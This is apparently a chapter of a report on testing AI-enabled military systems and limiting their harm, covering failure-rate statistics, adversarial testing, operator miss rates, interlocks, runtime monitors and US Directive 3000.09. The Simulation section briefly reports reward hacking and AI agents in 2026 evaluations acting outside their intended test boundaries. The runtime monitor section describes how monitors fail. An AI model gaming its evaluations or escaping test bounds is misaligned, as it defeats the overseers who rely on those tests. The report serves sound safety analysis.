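The other shortcut is to build separate versions of the program and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. If each fails once in a million inputs, two independent versions will fail together once in a trillion. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

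A year of testing may not reveal that failures are correlated. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year has only 8,760 hours, so testers would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would claim a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. Testers would make the same mistake if they multiplied a recogniser's error rate by the miss rate of an operator tested alone.

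### When the war differs from the tests

The formula gives the failure rate for the kind of cases in the test. When the cases in use differ from those in training or testing, which engineers call distribution shift, the failure rate can change even if the software stays the same.

Suppose a recogniser mislabels 0.1% of friendly jets in clear air and 5% in heavy dust, and 5% of the test flights take place in heavy dust. Its failure rate in the test is about 0.35%. In a desert war with heavy dust 60% of the time, the rate is about 3%, almost nine times as high. If the test range had no dust at all, the results would not reveal the problem.

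Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, or even knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. Machine learning has not made this easier. Aircraft designers know from physics that performance changes sharply near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), no comparable theory predicts where sharp changes will occur for most machine learning. Unacceptable behaviour may appear at scattered points across the range of conditions, not just at its edges.

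Testing every combination of conditions separately would solve part of the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions that are each present or absent, such as dust, darkness or jamming, can combine in 1,024 ways. At 299 trials each, testing them all would take 306,176 trials and would show only that the failure rate for each combination is below 1%.

Testers usually avoid this with design of experiments, a set of methods for choosing a few informative combinations to test and using the results to estimate performance in the rest. These estimates work when performance changes smoothly between the tested points. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning systems often don't behave this way, so the methods tend to make them look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still advocates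 design of experiments in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The two positions are compatible if programmes use the methods to estimate average performance and look for the worst cases another way, which is roughly what the guidebook recommends.

Trials also have to be independent. A programme may collect 299 tracks from only ten aircraft. If the recogniser's errors depend mainly on the aircraft, perhaps because of a faulty transponder or an unusual shape, those tracks amount to only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. Counting images as trials can greatly overstate the evidence, because a camera can produce 300 images of one tank in ten seconds.

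### When the enemy looks for failures

Random trials measure how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but an enemy will try. One way is to use an adversarial input, which is an input designed to cause an error, such as a pattern on a truck that makes an image classifier label it an ambulance.

Suppose one track in 10 million would fool the recogniser. The recogniser would then have about a 74% chance of passing 3 million random trials, and the programme could justifiably claim a failure rate below one in a million. But an enemy who discovers that track can fly it on every raid, and the recogniser will fail every time. Random trials can't protect against this, however many are run, because the enemy doesn't choose tracks at random.

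The Department of Defense therefore recommends adversarial testing, in which testers or their software search for failures and use each result to choose the next trial. For example, if the system mislabels an aircraft flying at 500 metres per second, they try nearby speeds and angles to find out which ones cause the error. This finds rare failures much more effectively than random testing.

The formula for estimating failure rates doesn't apply to adversarial trials. Ten failures in 299 such trials don't mean that the system fails 3% of the time, because the testers deliberately chose conditions likely to make it fail. Nor does finding no failures show that the rate is below 1%, because the testers may have missed some that an enemy with more time, or with a captured weapon to experiment on, may find. A programme needs both adversarial and representative trials, and should report their results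 separately.

### When the software changes

Littlewood and Strigini noted that trying to fix one fault can create another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a safety-critical program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without a failure. Earlier trials without a failure therefore count for less after each fix.

Retraining makes this harder to manage. In conventional software, a reviewer can often see which functions a small correction affects. Retraining a neural network on pictures of dusty aircraft can adjust millions of weights, including those the network uses in clear air. To keep its claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, the programme needs another 2,995 trials without a failure after every update, which would take three weeks of continuous testing at ten minutes per trial. But it may need to respond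 to an enemy's new decoy within days.

A system that learns while in use changes between engagements, so testers have no fixed version to assign a failure rate to. The Department of Defense says the repeated tests for such systems must cover worst-case as well as average performance, because a system can improve on average while developing a new and dangerous error.

Programmes can limit the cost by freezing the software between updates and replaying a library of recorded tracks through each new version. This catches old errors cheaply if they return. But if developers also use the library to correct the recogniser, it gradually becomes tuned to those tracks, and passing them again is weaker evidence that it will recognise others. Some of the tracks therefore have to stay hidden from the developers.

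### Testing the crew and the machine together

Only trials in which the machine's recommendation is wrong can measure how often an operator misses its errors. Showing with 95% confidence that this miss rate is below 1% takes 299 such trials without a miss.

If the recogniser errs 1% of the time, 299 errors take about 29,900 engagements to appear. At 20 engagements a day, this would take a crew just over four years. A better recogniser makes the test longer, because it gives the operator fewer errors to catch:

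| Machine's error rate | Engagements needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Engagements needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Engagements needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 2,990 | 29,950 |
| 1% | 2,900 | 29,900 | 299,500 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 | 299,000 | 2,995,000 |

Testing the operator and the machine as one system doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. If a recogniser errs 1% of the time and an operator misses 1% of those errors, together they cause one wrong engagement in 10,000, and showing this directly also takes about 30,000 trials. The direct test includes any dependence between their errors, so nobody has to estimate it, but the result holds only for the mix of engagements tested. If the war brings more hard cases, the programme's staff won't know whether the machine, the operator or both are to blame for any extra errors.

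Testers can shorten a trial by planting errors. If they put a wrong label on one recommendation in ten, they need 2,990 engagements to present 299 errors. If they mislabel half the recommendations, they need only 598. But operators soon notice that the labels are often wrong and start checking each one closely. The result is then likely to be too favourable, because the tested crew is more suspicious than the crew that will fight.

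The planted errors must also resemble those the machine makes. Swapping labels at random produces many errors that are easy to spot, such as a slow aircraft labelled "missile" despite a valid transponder reply. Testers can find better examples in the recogniser's test record. They can reuse every friendly jet it mislabelled in earlier trials, together with everything the crew would have seen at the time, including a silent transponder or a missing flight plan.

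A programme could keep the errors rare by spreading them over many crews and long exercises. If thirty crews each faced 1,000 engagements, with errors planted in 1% of them, they would see 300 errors in total. If they caught all 300, the average miss rate would probably be below 1%. But each crew would have seen only ten errors, and catching all ten rules out only miss rates above 26% for that crew. A few poor crews could therefore go undetected, which matters because a battery depends on whichever crew is on duty.

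Crews' feelings about a system are easier to measure than the number of errors they miss. The operational test office says in its annual report that examining operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is more critical than ever, and that surveys are often the only way to do so. Surveys can show that a display is exhausting to use, but they can't replace tests with planted errors, because pilots in earlier experiments sincerely remembered cues that had never appeared.

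Planning software is even harder to test, because each trial has to last until the consequences of the plan appear. For the planner that defends a city, one trial takes a whole day, from moving the radar in the morning to identifying the stray airliner in the evening. With a real commander, 299 such trials would take 2,990 hours, and 2,995 trials would take more than eight years of daily sessions. A simulated commander could complete many more trials, but they wouldn't test whether a real commander can foresee the consequences.

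### Simulation

The operational test office says in its annual report that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible", so testers need simulation to cover the rest. For example, they cannot fly a real airliner with a dead transponder through a defended area. Simulation can also produce thousands of raids overnight, and automated tools for adversarial testing generally require a simulator.

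A simulated trial shows how the weapon behaves in the simulator. A simulator that didn't model electromagnetic interference could have replayed the night the F/A-18 was lost 3 million times without producing the false missile track.

Testers have to validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with physical trials. If they repeat 299 simulated engagements on a real range and get the same result each time, they can be 95% confident that the simulator and the range disagree in fewer than 1% of such engagements. But the weapon's real failures could all lie within that 1%, so a simulated failure rate of 1 in a million is compatible with a real one of almost 1 in 100. Without some other reason to trust the simulator, testers can't claim a lower failure rate than the live trials alone support.

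Engineers understand missile flight well enough to trust a calculation for a speed between two tested ones. They have much less reason to trust a simulation of an enemy commander or a smoke-filled street. The Department of Defense similarly asks whether artificial training and test data are operationally equivalent to real data. A simulator is also valid only for a stated use. One that predicts radar tracks accurately may be useless for testing whether a tired crew reads the transponder display. The annual report calls for continuous validation.

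Systems that learn by trial and error need particular care in testing because they may exploit the simulator. The Department of Defense tells testers to look for "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. AI agents under evaluation in 2026 acted outside the test boundary their evaluators intended, so testers of planning software also have to check that the boundary holds.

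### US guidance and the people who apply it

The Pentagon has issued several documents on testing such systems in the past two years. The February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still designing a system. A companion for autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. Operational testing comes later and examines whether ordinary military users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

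The February guidebook states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and their behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, when they can still influence the requirements and the choice of data.

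They also warn against rewarding a contractor for the wrong result. In their example, a contractor developing a chemical weapons detector earns more for each attack the detector catches. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. Similarly, an air-defence programme that rewarded its contractor only for detecting missiles would encourage a system that mislabels more friendly jets as missiles.

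The guidebook's most useful advice about an approving operator is to assess the human side of a proposed arrangement before anyone chooses a machine-learning design. If people can't interact with the software as needed, the programme has to redesign the system even if the software performs well. This advice would fill part of the gap in guidance that Navy researchers described in 2021. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of safety engineering, among other topics, to later editions.

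Independent oversight of operational tests has shrunk. The armed services conduct most of these tests themselves, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews them for the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the director's office, citing a review that had found redundant work. Before the cuts, the office had 94 employees according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), or 126 authorised civilian positions according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) and a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). All three sources report that the order left 30 civilians.

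*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results. Adding up the positions in its table, the office had 89 civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, a drop that GAO attributes to several factors. The office therefore had about three programmes for each civilian position before the cuts and nearly six just after them. If the list still had 173 programmes when the office had 45 positions, there would be fewer than four for each.

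The ratio doesn't account for expertise or outside help. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. When a support contract stopped, the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months. GAO also found that some processes had become simpler. Former officials told Defense One in 2025 that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do the work the law requires, according to CBS News.

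New weapons may escape the office's attention altogether. The Pentagon can develop systems through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and Military Times reports that by February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route. The office's staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Fewer outsiders are therefore in a position to ask whether anyone has measured the crew's miss rate, and the service buying the weapon has less incentive than they do to ask, though none of this shows that a particular weapon is unsafe.

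### What a small number of trials can do

The large numbers apply to proving that failures are very rare. Testing has other uses that need far fewer trials.

A few trials can find faults, especially early in development. In the experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, the second repair alone cut the failure rate from 98% to 11%. A repair like that prevents mishaps, even if nobody can yet say how many will still happen.

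Comparing two versions also takes fairly few trials, because testers can run both on the same tracks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tracks, the new recogniser corrects 40 of the old one's errors but makes 15 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The testers can be confident that the new version makes fewer errors on tracks of this kind. They should still check whether any of the 15 new errors could kill a pilot.

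Tests can also map a system's operating envelope, the stated places, times, targets and conditions in which it has been judged safe to use. The recogniser that failed 0.1% of the time in clear air and 5% in dust could still be useful if a rule forbade using it in dust. Such a rule keeps the conditions of use closer to those of the tests, which makes all the other test results a better guide to how the system will perform in war. But it doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to test, and it only works if commanders follow it even when they are under attack.

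Refuting a safety claim takes the fewest trials. If a recogniser is supposed to fail once in 1,000 trials but fails three times in the first 100, the claim is almost certainly false, since a recogniser that good would do this badly less than once in 6,000 such tests. Testers can refute claims about the crew in the same way. Suppose a safety case relies on an operator who misses 5% of the machine's errors, and testers plant 20 errors among 180 correct recommendations. If the operator misses eight, the claim is very unlikely to be true, because an operator with a 5% miss rate would miss eight or more only about three times in a million such tests. At one recommendation a minute, the test takes less than four hours. If the operator catches all 20, the test establishes much less, because the miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

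## Which safeguards do not depend on the operator's foresight?

Engineers can limit the harm that learned software does even when they can't predict its behaviour. They can restrict where, when and how often it may use force, and they can let simpler equipment override it. The F-16 fighter, for example, has an automatic system that takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots. Such safeguards work best when the hazard depends on things that equipment can measure, like height, distance and elapsed time. They do much less to protect a civilian who is inside the permitted area and looks like a target.

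### Limits on area, time, shots and targets

Suppose a loitering munition searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, looking for an enemy missile launcher. Its recogniser mistakes one unusual type of civilian lorry for a launcher, and on average one such lorry appears in the area every ten hours. The expected number of mistaken lorries is proportional to area multiplied by time:

| Area searched | Time allowed | Expected number of mistaken lorries | Chance of at least one | Chance that the launcher appears within the limits |
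|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 0.20 | 18% | 100% |
| 50 km² | 2 hours | 0.10 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 km² | 1 hour | 0.05 | 5% | 25% |

Halving both the area and the time cuts the expected number of times the recogniser makes a given mistake to a quarter. The commander doesn't need to know why it makes the mistake, or even that it does.

The last column shows the loss of military usefulness, assuming the launcher is equally likely to appear anywhere and at any time. Under that assumption, the limits reduce the munition's usefulness as much as they reduce the danger, just as a veto without information stops harmless and harmful actions at the same rate. Limits reduce danger more than usefulness when the commander knows something about the enemy, and commanders are much more likely to have this kind of knowledge than to understand a neural network. For example, if there is an 80% chance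 that the launcher is in the northern half and, independently, an 80% chance that it will appear in the first hour, the tightest limits keep 64% of the chance of finding it with a quarter of the exposure. The exposure is lower still if the northern half has fewer roads.

Limiting where and how long a weapon can operate makes a mishap less likely, and limiting its shots caps the number of mishaps. A drone with eight missiles that mistakes lorries for launchers could destroy eight lorries before anyone noticed the fault. If it has to stop after two shots until a person has seen the results, it could destroy only two before that check, although the pause may let a real launcher escape. CNAS advises armed forces to add up the possible damage from all weapons of one type operating at the same time, because identical copies are likely to share a flaw. By that measure, 50 single-shot munitions released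 together could cause up to 50 mishaps.

The main US guidance on such limits is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which contains 36 precepts for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems. It recommends bounding every autonomous function that matters for safety, and lists five kinds of bound:

- an operator authorises the function
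- an operator oversees it and can step in
- the function may run only for a stated time
- it may run only in a stated space
- it may steer or move the vehicle only within stated limits.

Programmes choose among these according to the risk. The U.S. Department of Defense asks them to consider automatic enforcement of the last three where human control in or on the loop isn't feasible. A weapon with an approving operator might therefore go without automatic limits. People often miss a machine's errors, so applying the limits whether or not human control is feasible would be safer. The precepts are also advisory, so a programme can depart from one if it records an engineering reason and the responsible authority accepts any added risk.

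Time limits also deal with outdated approvals. The earlier edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), warned that an unmanned system might deliver a weapon to a target that was no longer hostile, a change that a person would have noticed. Under the 2021 precepts, each target approval should expire after a time suited to the mission. If communications fail, the weapon should not choose new targets by itself.

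According to Puscas, the chair of the UN expert group listed similar limits on tasks, target profiles, duration and area for each attack. The group's 2020 report also recognised that effective human control does not have to mean direct manual control.

A limit on target type is much stronger when the weapon's hardware enforces it than when recognition software does. If the software labels a lorry as a launcher, a rule to attack only launchers won't protect the lorry. A seeker that responds only to radar transmissions will ignore almost every lorry, but it may still home in on a radar on a hospital roof.

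Limits on area fail if the weapon is wrong about its own position, and an enemy can cause that error by jamming or faking navigation signals. They also don't protect anything inside the boundary. The airliner in the earlier example flew into the airspace the battery was there to defend, and the Minab school stood on a site that people had approved as a target.

### Arming conditions and other interlocks

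A typical artillery fuze stays safe until it has sensed both the shock of firing and the spin of the shell in flight. Dropping the shell from a truck produces a shock but no spin, so the fuze doesn't arm. Both conditions are simple and physical, and neither involves target-recognition software.

The U.S. Department of Defense wants to keep this separation in unmanned weapons. Under its guide, AI functions should not control the circuits that ignite a rocket motor or release a bomb, and should not be able to bypass the arming features. Firing should require at least two independent messages in the right order, each produced by a separate action, and the arm and fire messages should not both originate on board the launching vehicle. Designers should also connect electrical power to the firing circuits as late as possible. One of the guide's examples is a defensive system that detects a false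 radar image while its power is still connected.

The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 also began with a false track. If firing had required a second action from the crew, the order to bring the launchers to ready would probably have readied them without firing.

These interlocks prevent accidental and incomplete commands, but they don't stop a deliberate command based on a mistake. Under the guide, the controller that sends the two messages can be either a person or authorised software. A program that has wrongly classified a jet as a missile could therefore send both messages in the correct order. To prevent this, at least one condition has to concern the target itself, such as the absence of a valid friendly signal, though even that wouldn't protect a jet whose transponder is dead.

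Two interlocks provide their full protection only if they fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other, both fail together once in a million. But if a power surge that can defeat both occurs once in 10,000 demands, they fail together about 100 times as often. A third interlock on the same power supply would hardly help.

People also switch interlocks off, especially for maintenance and training. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) requires designs that prevent anyone from accidentally leaving an interlock overridden when the weapon returns to service. It also forbids computer control of the override.

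### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks software while it is running. In the usual arrangement, called a simplex design, a complex program does the normal work and a much simpler backup can take over. The monitor compares a few measurements with fixed limits and uses the result to select which program is in control. Because the monitor and the backup are small, engineers can review and test them thoroughly even when they can't do so for the complex program.

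The U.S. Department of Defense cites ASTM F3269-17, a civilian drone standard. The standard describes a design in which a trusted monitor and trusted recovery functions keep an untrusted function, which may be learned or adaptive, within safe flight limits.

Suppose a drone with a learned navigator has to stay inside a square 10 kilometres wide. It flies at 50 metres per second, its position may be wrong by 100 metres, the monitor takes up to a second to react, and the drone needs 400 metres to turn round. The monitor must then take over at this distance from the boundary:

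100 + (50 × 1) + 400 = 550 metres

An engineer can check this sum for every position without knowing anything about the navigator. But the navigator can use only an inner square 8.9 kilometres wide, which reduces its usable area by about a fifth.

The same method doesn't work for a rule such as "do not attack civilians". A monitor can detect that a weapon has left its zone by comparing its measured position with a stated line, and the correct response, turning back, is known in advance. There is no equivalent measurement for whether someone is a civilian. Because no simple, provable program can distinguish civilians from fighters, a monitor would need its own recogniser at least as good as the one it was checking, and it would be just as hard to verify.

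Engineers can write rules based on proxies for a hazard, such as the distance to a listed hospital or the speed of a radar track. These rules help, but they protect only listed hospitals and aircraft that can be identified by their speed. The U.S. Department of Defense also suggests rejecting any prediction that falls outside the model's confidence boundaries and returning the decision to a person. This catches errors when the software is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong, as image classifiers were when they labelled patterns of static as animals.

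A monitor can fail too. If it gets its position from the same receiver as the navigator, one false navigation signal gives both the wrong position. The monitor may also stop running, so NATO requires the system to detect a failure of the safety program and go to a safe state. NATO also calls for watchdog timers, which are countdowns that the software must keep resetting. If the software freezes, the countdown runs out and the system shuts down safely. NATO warns designers not to put the reset inside a loop where the software could get stuck and keep resetting the timer.

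The US guide uses the term "deterministic checkpoint" for both monitors of this kind and an operator who reviews the software's plan. The term doesn't fit the operator, because a verified program always gives the same answer for the same measurements, while an operator's answer can depend on the time of night and on the previous hundred recommendations.

### When the aircraft overrides the pilot

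The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reverses the usual arrangement by having the machine guard against pilot error. It repeatedly predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When a crash is imminent, it automatically recovers the aircraft, according to DefenceTalk. It needs no action from the pilot, who may be distracted, overloaded or unconscious, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

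The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated and older counts were lower, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory says that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is an estimate by an organisation that helped develop the system, but the individual rescues are strong evidence that it works.

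Fighter Sweep, a website for fighter pilots, describes a rescue in which an instructor was calling on a student to pull up from a dive when the system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery. The instructor understood the danger but had no means of moving the student's controls, as the system did.

Air Combat Command reports that by late 2010 the automatic ground collision avoidance system had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, they rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. The Air Force is still developing the system. A photo caption by Teichmann (2026), in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, describes an expansion and upgrade of the F-16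 version under way in April.

Avoiding ground collisions suits automation unusually well. The ground is fixed and, unlike an enemy, can't disguise itself or learn from earlier flights. Engineers can define a collision with a few numbers. The right response is nearly always to climb, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. A battery that has to tell a jet from a missile has none of these advantages. But some weapon hazards are similar to a ground collision, including leaving a permitted area, firing along a line that crosses friendly troops, or continuing to search after the allowed time. For those hazards, the F-16's collision-avoidance system is a good reason to give an automatic safeguard priority over the person or software in control.

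### Aborting an attack, and the search for a safe state

An abort command lets an operator stop a system after something has gone wrong, even if nobody foresaw it. The U.S. Department of Defense recommends keeping this function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own communications path, so that a fault in the AI can't block it. Activating the abort switch should take two actions in a set order to prevent accidental use, but the operator must be able to complete both before the mishap.

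After an abort the system has to do something, and the guide calls for designers to choose a safe state in advance. This can be hard. In one of the guide's examples, a steering cable snapped on an unmanned boat, which went into its preset safe state and circled until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

An armed drone that loses its radio link has no obviously safe choice:

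- If it continues, it may attack on the basis of old information.
- If it circles, it will eventually fall on whatever is below.
- If it flies home, it may arrive with a live weapon or reveal the location of its base.
- If it destroys itself, the debris may hit people on the ground.

The link may fail just after the drone has received an order to fire. Under the guide, the drone should default to "the planned or expected state" once communications return, so the designers must decide in advance whether it should fire in the meantime. The drone must also distinguish an unexpected loss of communications from planned radio silence. Otherwise, the radio silence of an ordinary surprise attack would trigger the emergency response.

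For the air-defence battery, even holding fire isn't safe if the target is a missile. The guide defines a safe state in two ways. In the main text, it is one whose risk is acceptable in the circumstances, so a weapon that is armed and engaging a target can still be safe, "except to the enemy". In the glossary, it is one in which the system cannot harm humans. Only the first definition can apply during an attack, and it requires someone to compare the danger of firing with the danger of stopping.

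NATO requires at least one safe state for each phase of a weapon's use. It also allows a "battle short", a setting that keeps equipment running under conditions that would normally shut it down. Analysis must have shown that the risk is acceptable, and it must be impossible to activate the setting by accident. Designers include it because stopping in the middle of a fight can be more dangerous than continuing.

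### A second sensor or a second recogniser

Another approach is to require two sources to agree before the battery fires. Suppose a recogniser mislabels 10 of every 1,000 friendly jets as missiles, and the programme adds an equally accurate one from another company. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel one jet in 10,000. If the second repeated half of the first one's errors, both would mislabel 50 in 10,000.

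Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program suggests that separately developed systems will make overlapping errors. Students at two universities wrote the versions independently, and each version used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. The errors of two neural networks might overlap even more if both were trained on the same pictures, since neither would have learned from a rare aircraft missing from that collection.

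Identical backups are a weak safeguard against software faults. CNAS cites a retired general's account of eight F-22s crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. A second copy of the same software would have shut down at the same moment.

Adding a different type of sensor is usually better than adding a second program that analyses the same data. An infrared camera may show that an aircraft has wings when the radar can measure only its speed and height. The ground radars in the Petrov incident were useful for the same reason. Different sensors can still fail together, for example if a decoy imitates both the heat and the radar reflection of a missile. Weapons programmes therefore need to test each sensor on the cases that the other got wrong.

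Requiring agreement also lets either recogniser block a correct launch. If each independently misses 1% of real missiles, the battery will fail to fire at almost 2% of them. A commander might accept that rate on a quiet day with many airliners about, but not during a raid.

### Where human judgment works better

All these safeguards depend on people to choose the limits, but people can do that before the attack, when they have more time and can consult others.

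In the earlier example of the city's air defence, the commander couldn't have predicted the danger to the airliner, but a staff officer could have written a rule the day before requiring that at least one extra means of identifying a stray aircraft always cover the civil air route. A simple program could check each recommendation against that rule. Moving the radar at 09:00 would pass because the fighter patrol was still in range. Sending the patrol south at 13:00 would fail, and the commander would see the reason on the screen. The program wouldn't need to predict anything, but it would work only if someone had thought of the air route when writing the rules.

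The second task is to approve plans whose worst case is stated. The U.S. Department of Defense outlines a suitable procedure, in which the checkpoint gets a plan from the autonomous function, compares it with the limits, and sends both the plan and the result to the operator, who decides. The operator's screen could also show the worst outcome that the limits allow. For the loitering munition, the screen might show that the weapon can destroy one vehicle anywhere in a given area of 50 square kilometres during the next hour, and that a bus route crosses the area.

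The commander then has to decide whether finding the launcher is worth the risk of hitting a bus. This is much like deciding whether to fire artillery near a village, and it doesn't require knowledge of the recogniser. The worst case should come from the limits and a map, not from the planner's forecast, which may leave out whatever its designers forgot. When the stated worst case is too bad to accept, such as "any aircraft within 30 kilometres", the commander can tighten the limits or refuse.

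The third task is to stop the system when a simple sign appears, without first having to work out what went wrong. Commanders might order a crew to stop the battery if:

- a neighbouring unit reports that it can't see the target
- a friendly aircraft goes missing after a launch
- the battery fires twice within an hour when nobody expected an attack.

A monitor could handle the third sign, but people are more useful for the first two, because the news may arrive by telephone or radio and never enter the weapon's computers. The stop order must still come in time to matter. CNAS notes that an attentive person can use the brake in a slow self-driving car, but that grabbing the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control". Similarly, a stop order can save the second jet if the battery fires one missile a minute, but not if it fires ten in five seconds.

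An enemy who learns which signs lead a crew to stop the battery may try to fake them, for instance by sending false radio reports before a raid. Crews would need a way to authenticate reports and a rule for restarting the battery. But a crew's ability to respond to these signs is easier to test than its foresight. Trainers can stage a false track and a call from a neighbouring unit several times in an afternoon, and record how often and how quickly the crew stops the battery.

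## Do military rules require proof that human oversight works?

US and British rules require armed forces to give people a role in decisions to use force, and to train and test for that role. Neither country's rules require a programme to measure how often its operators stop a mistake. The main US directive comes closest, because it requires senior officials to verify that operators can exercise judgment over certain autonomous weapons before these enter service. But a weapon that only attacks targets an operator has approved is exempt from that review, so the directive requires less evidence about the operator for the weapons whose safety depends most on the operator's approval.

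### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human in the loop, since a commander can also exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release an autonomous weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". When the Pentagon issued the current version, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023).

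Several of these requirements correspond to the conditions of intervention:

- **Noticing and understanding:** the operator's screen must give clear feedback on the system's status and show which actions are left to the operator.
- **Foreseeing:** operators and commanders must have training that helps them understand the system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions.
- **A means to act:** operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

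The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, but it does require limits that don't depend on the operator's foresight. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour, and further tests after the software changes. Its definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so the tests should look for cases such as a crew approving a shot at a friendly jet because of a misleading display. This gives testers good grounds for planting errors in crew trials, but the directive doesn't tell them to do so. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence", which the directive doesn't quantify. It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible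 for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### Who has to see the evidence

Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, they verify that the design includes what people need to exercise judgment. Before fielding, they verify that the interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment. The second review therefore requires evidence, not just an operator's presence.

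However, showing that a crew can exercise judgment doesn't show that its judgment prevents mishaps. The wording seems to allow a programme either to stage a quiet exercise in which the crew refuses one obviously wrong recommendation or to test the crew on the 299 planted errors needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

Many weapons don't need this review at all. The main exemptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
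- operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select equipment and not people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way.

A battery guarding an air base would probably be exempt from senior review whether its crew approved each shot or only watched. A weapon whose software finds targets, ranks them and suggests when to fire still counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. The directive doesn't specify how much the operator must know or check before that choice counts as control. Adding an approval step can therefore exempt a weapon from senior review, much as it can lower the software's criticality rating under MIL-STD-882E.

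Exempt weapons still need the tests, the clear displays and the training. But the armed service only has to certify that its operators have received the training, not that they catch errors afterwards. The directive also covers only weapons, so it probably excludes most software that recommends targets to a headquarters.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised these waivers and the ambiguity of the directive's key terms. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon had disclosed little about the reviews despite months of questions.

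### Is the directive still in force?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon put their AI models to "any lawful use". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the order had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment.

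Later evidence suggests that the requirement survived. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That instruction would be odd if the directive's central rule had already been dropped. A Bloomberg report later that month, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also described human judgment as current policy. The January memo may still have changed how strictly officials apply the requirement.

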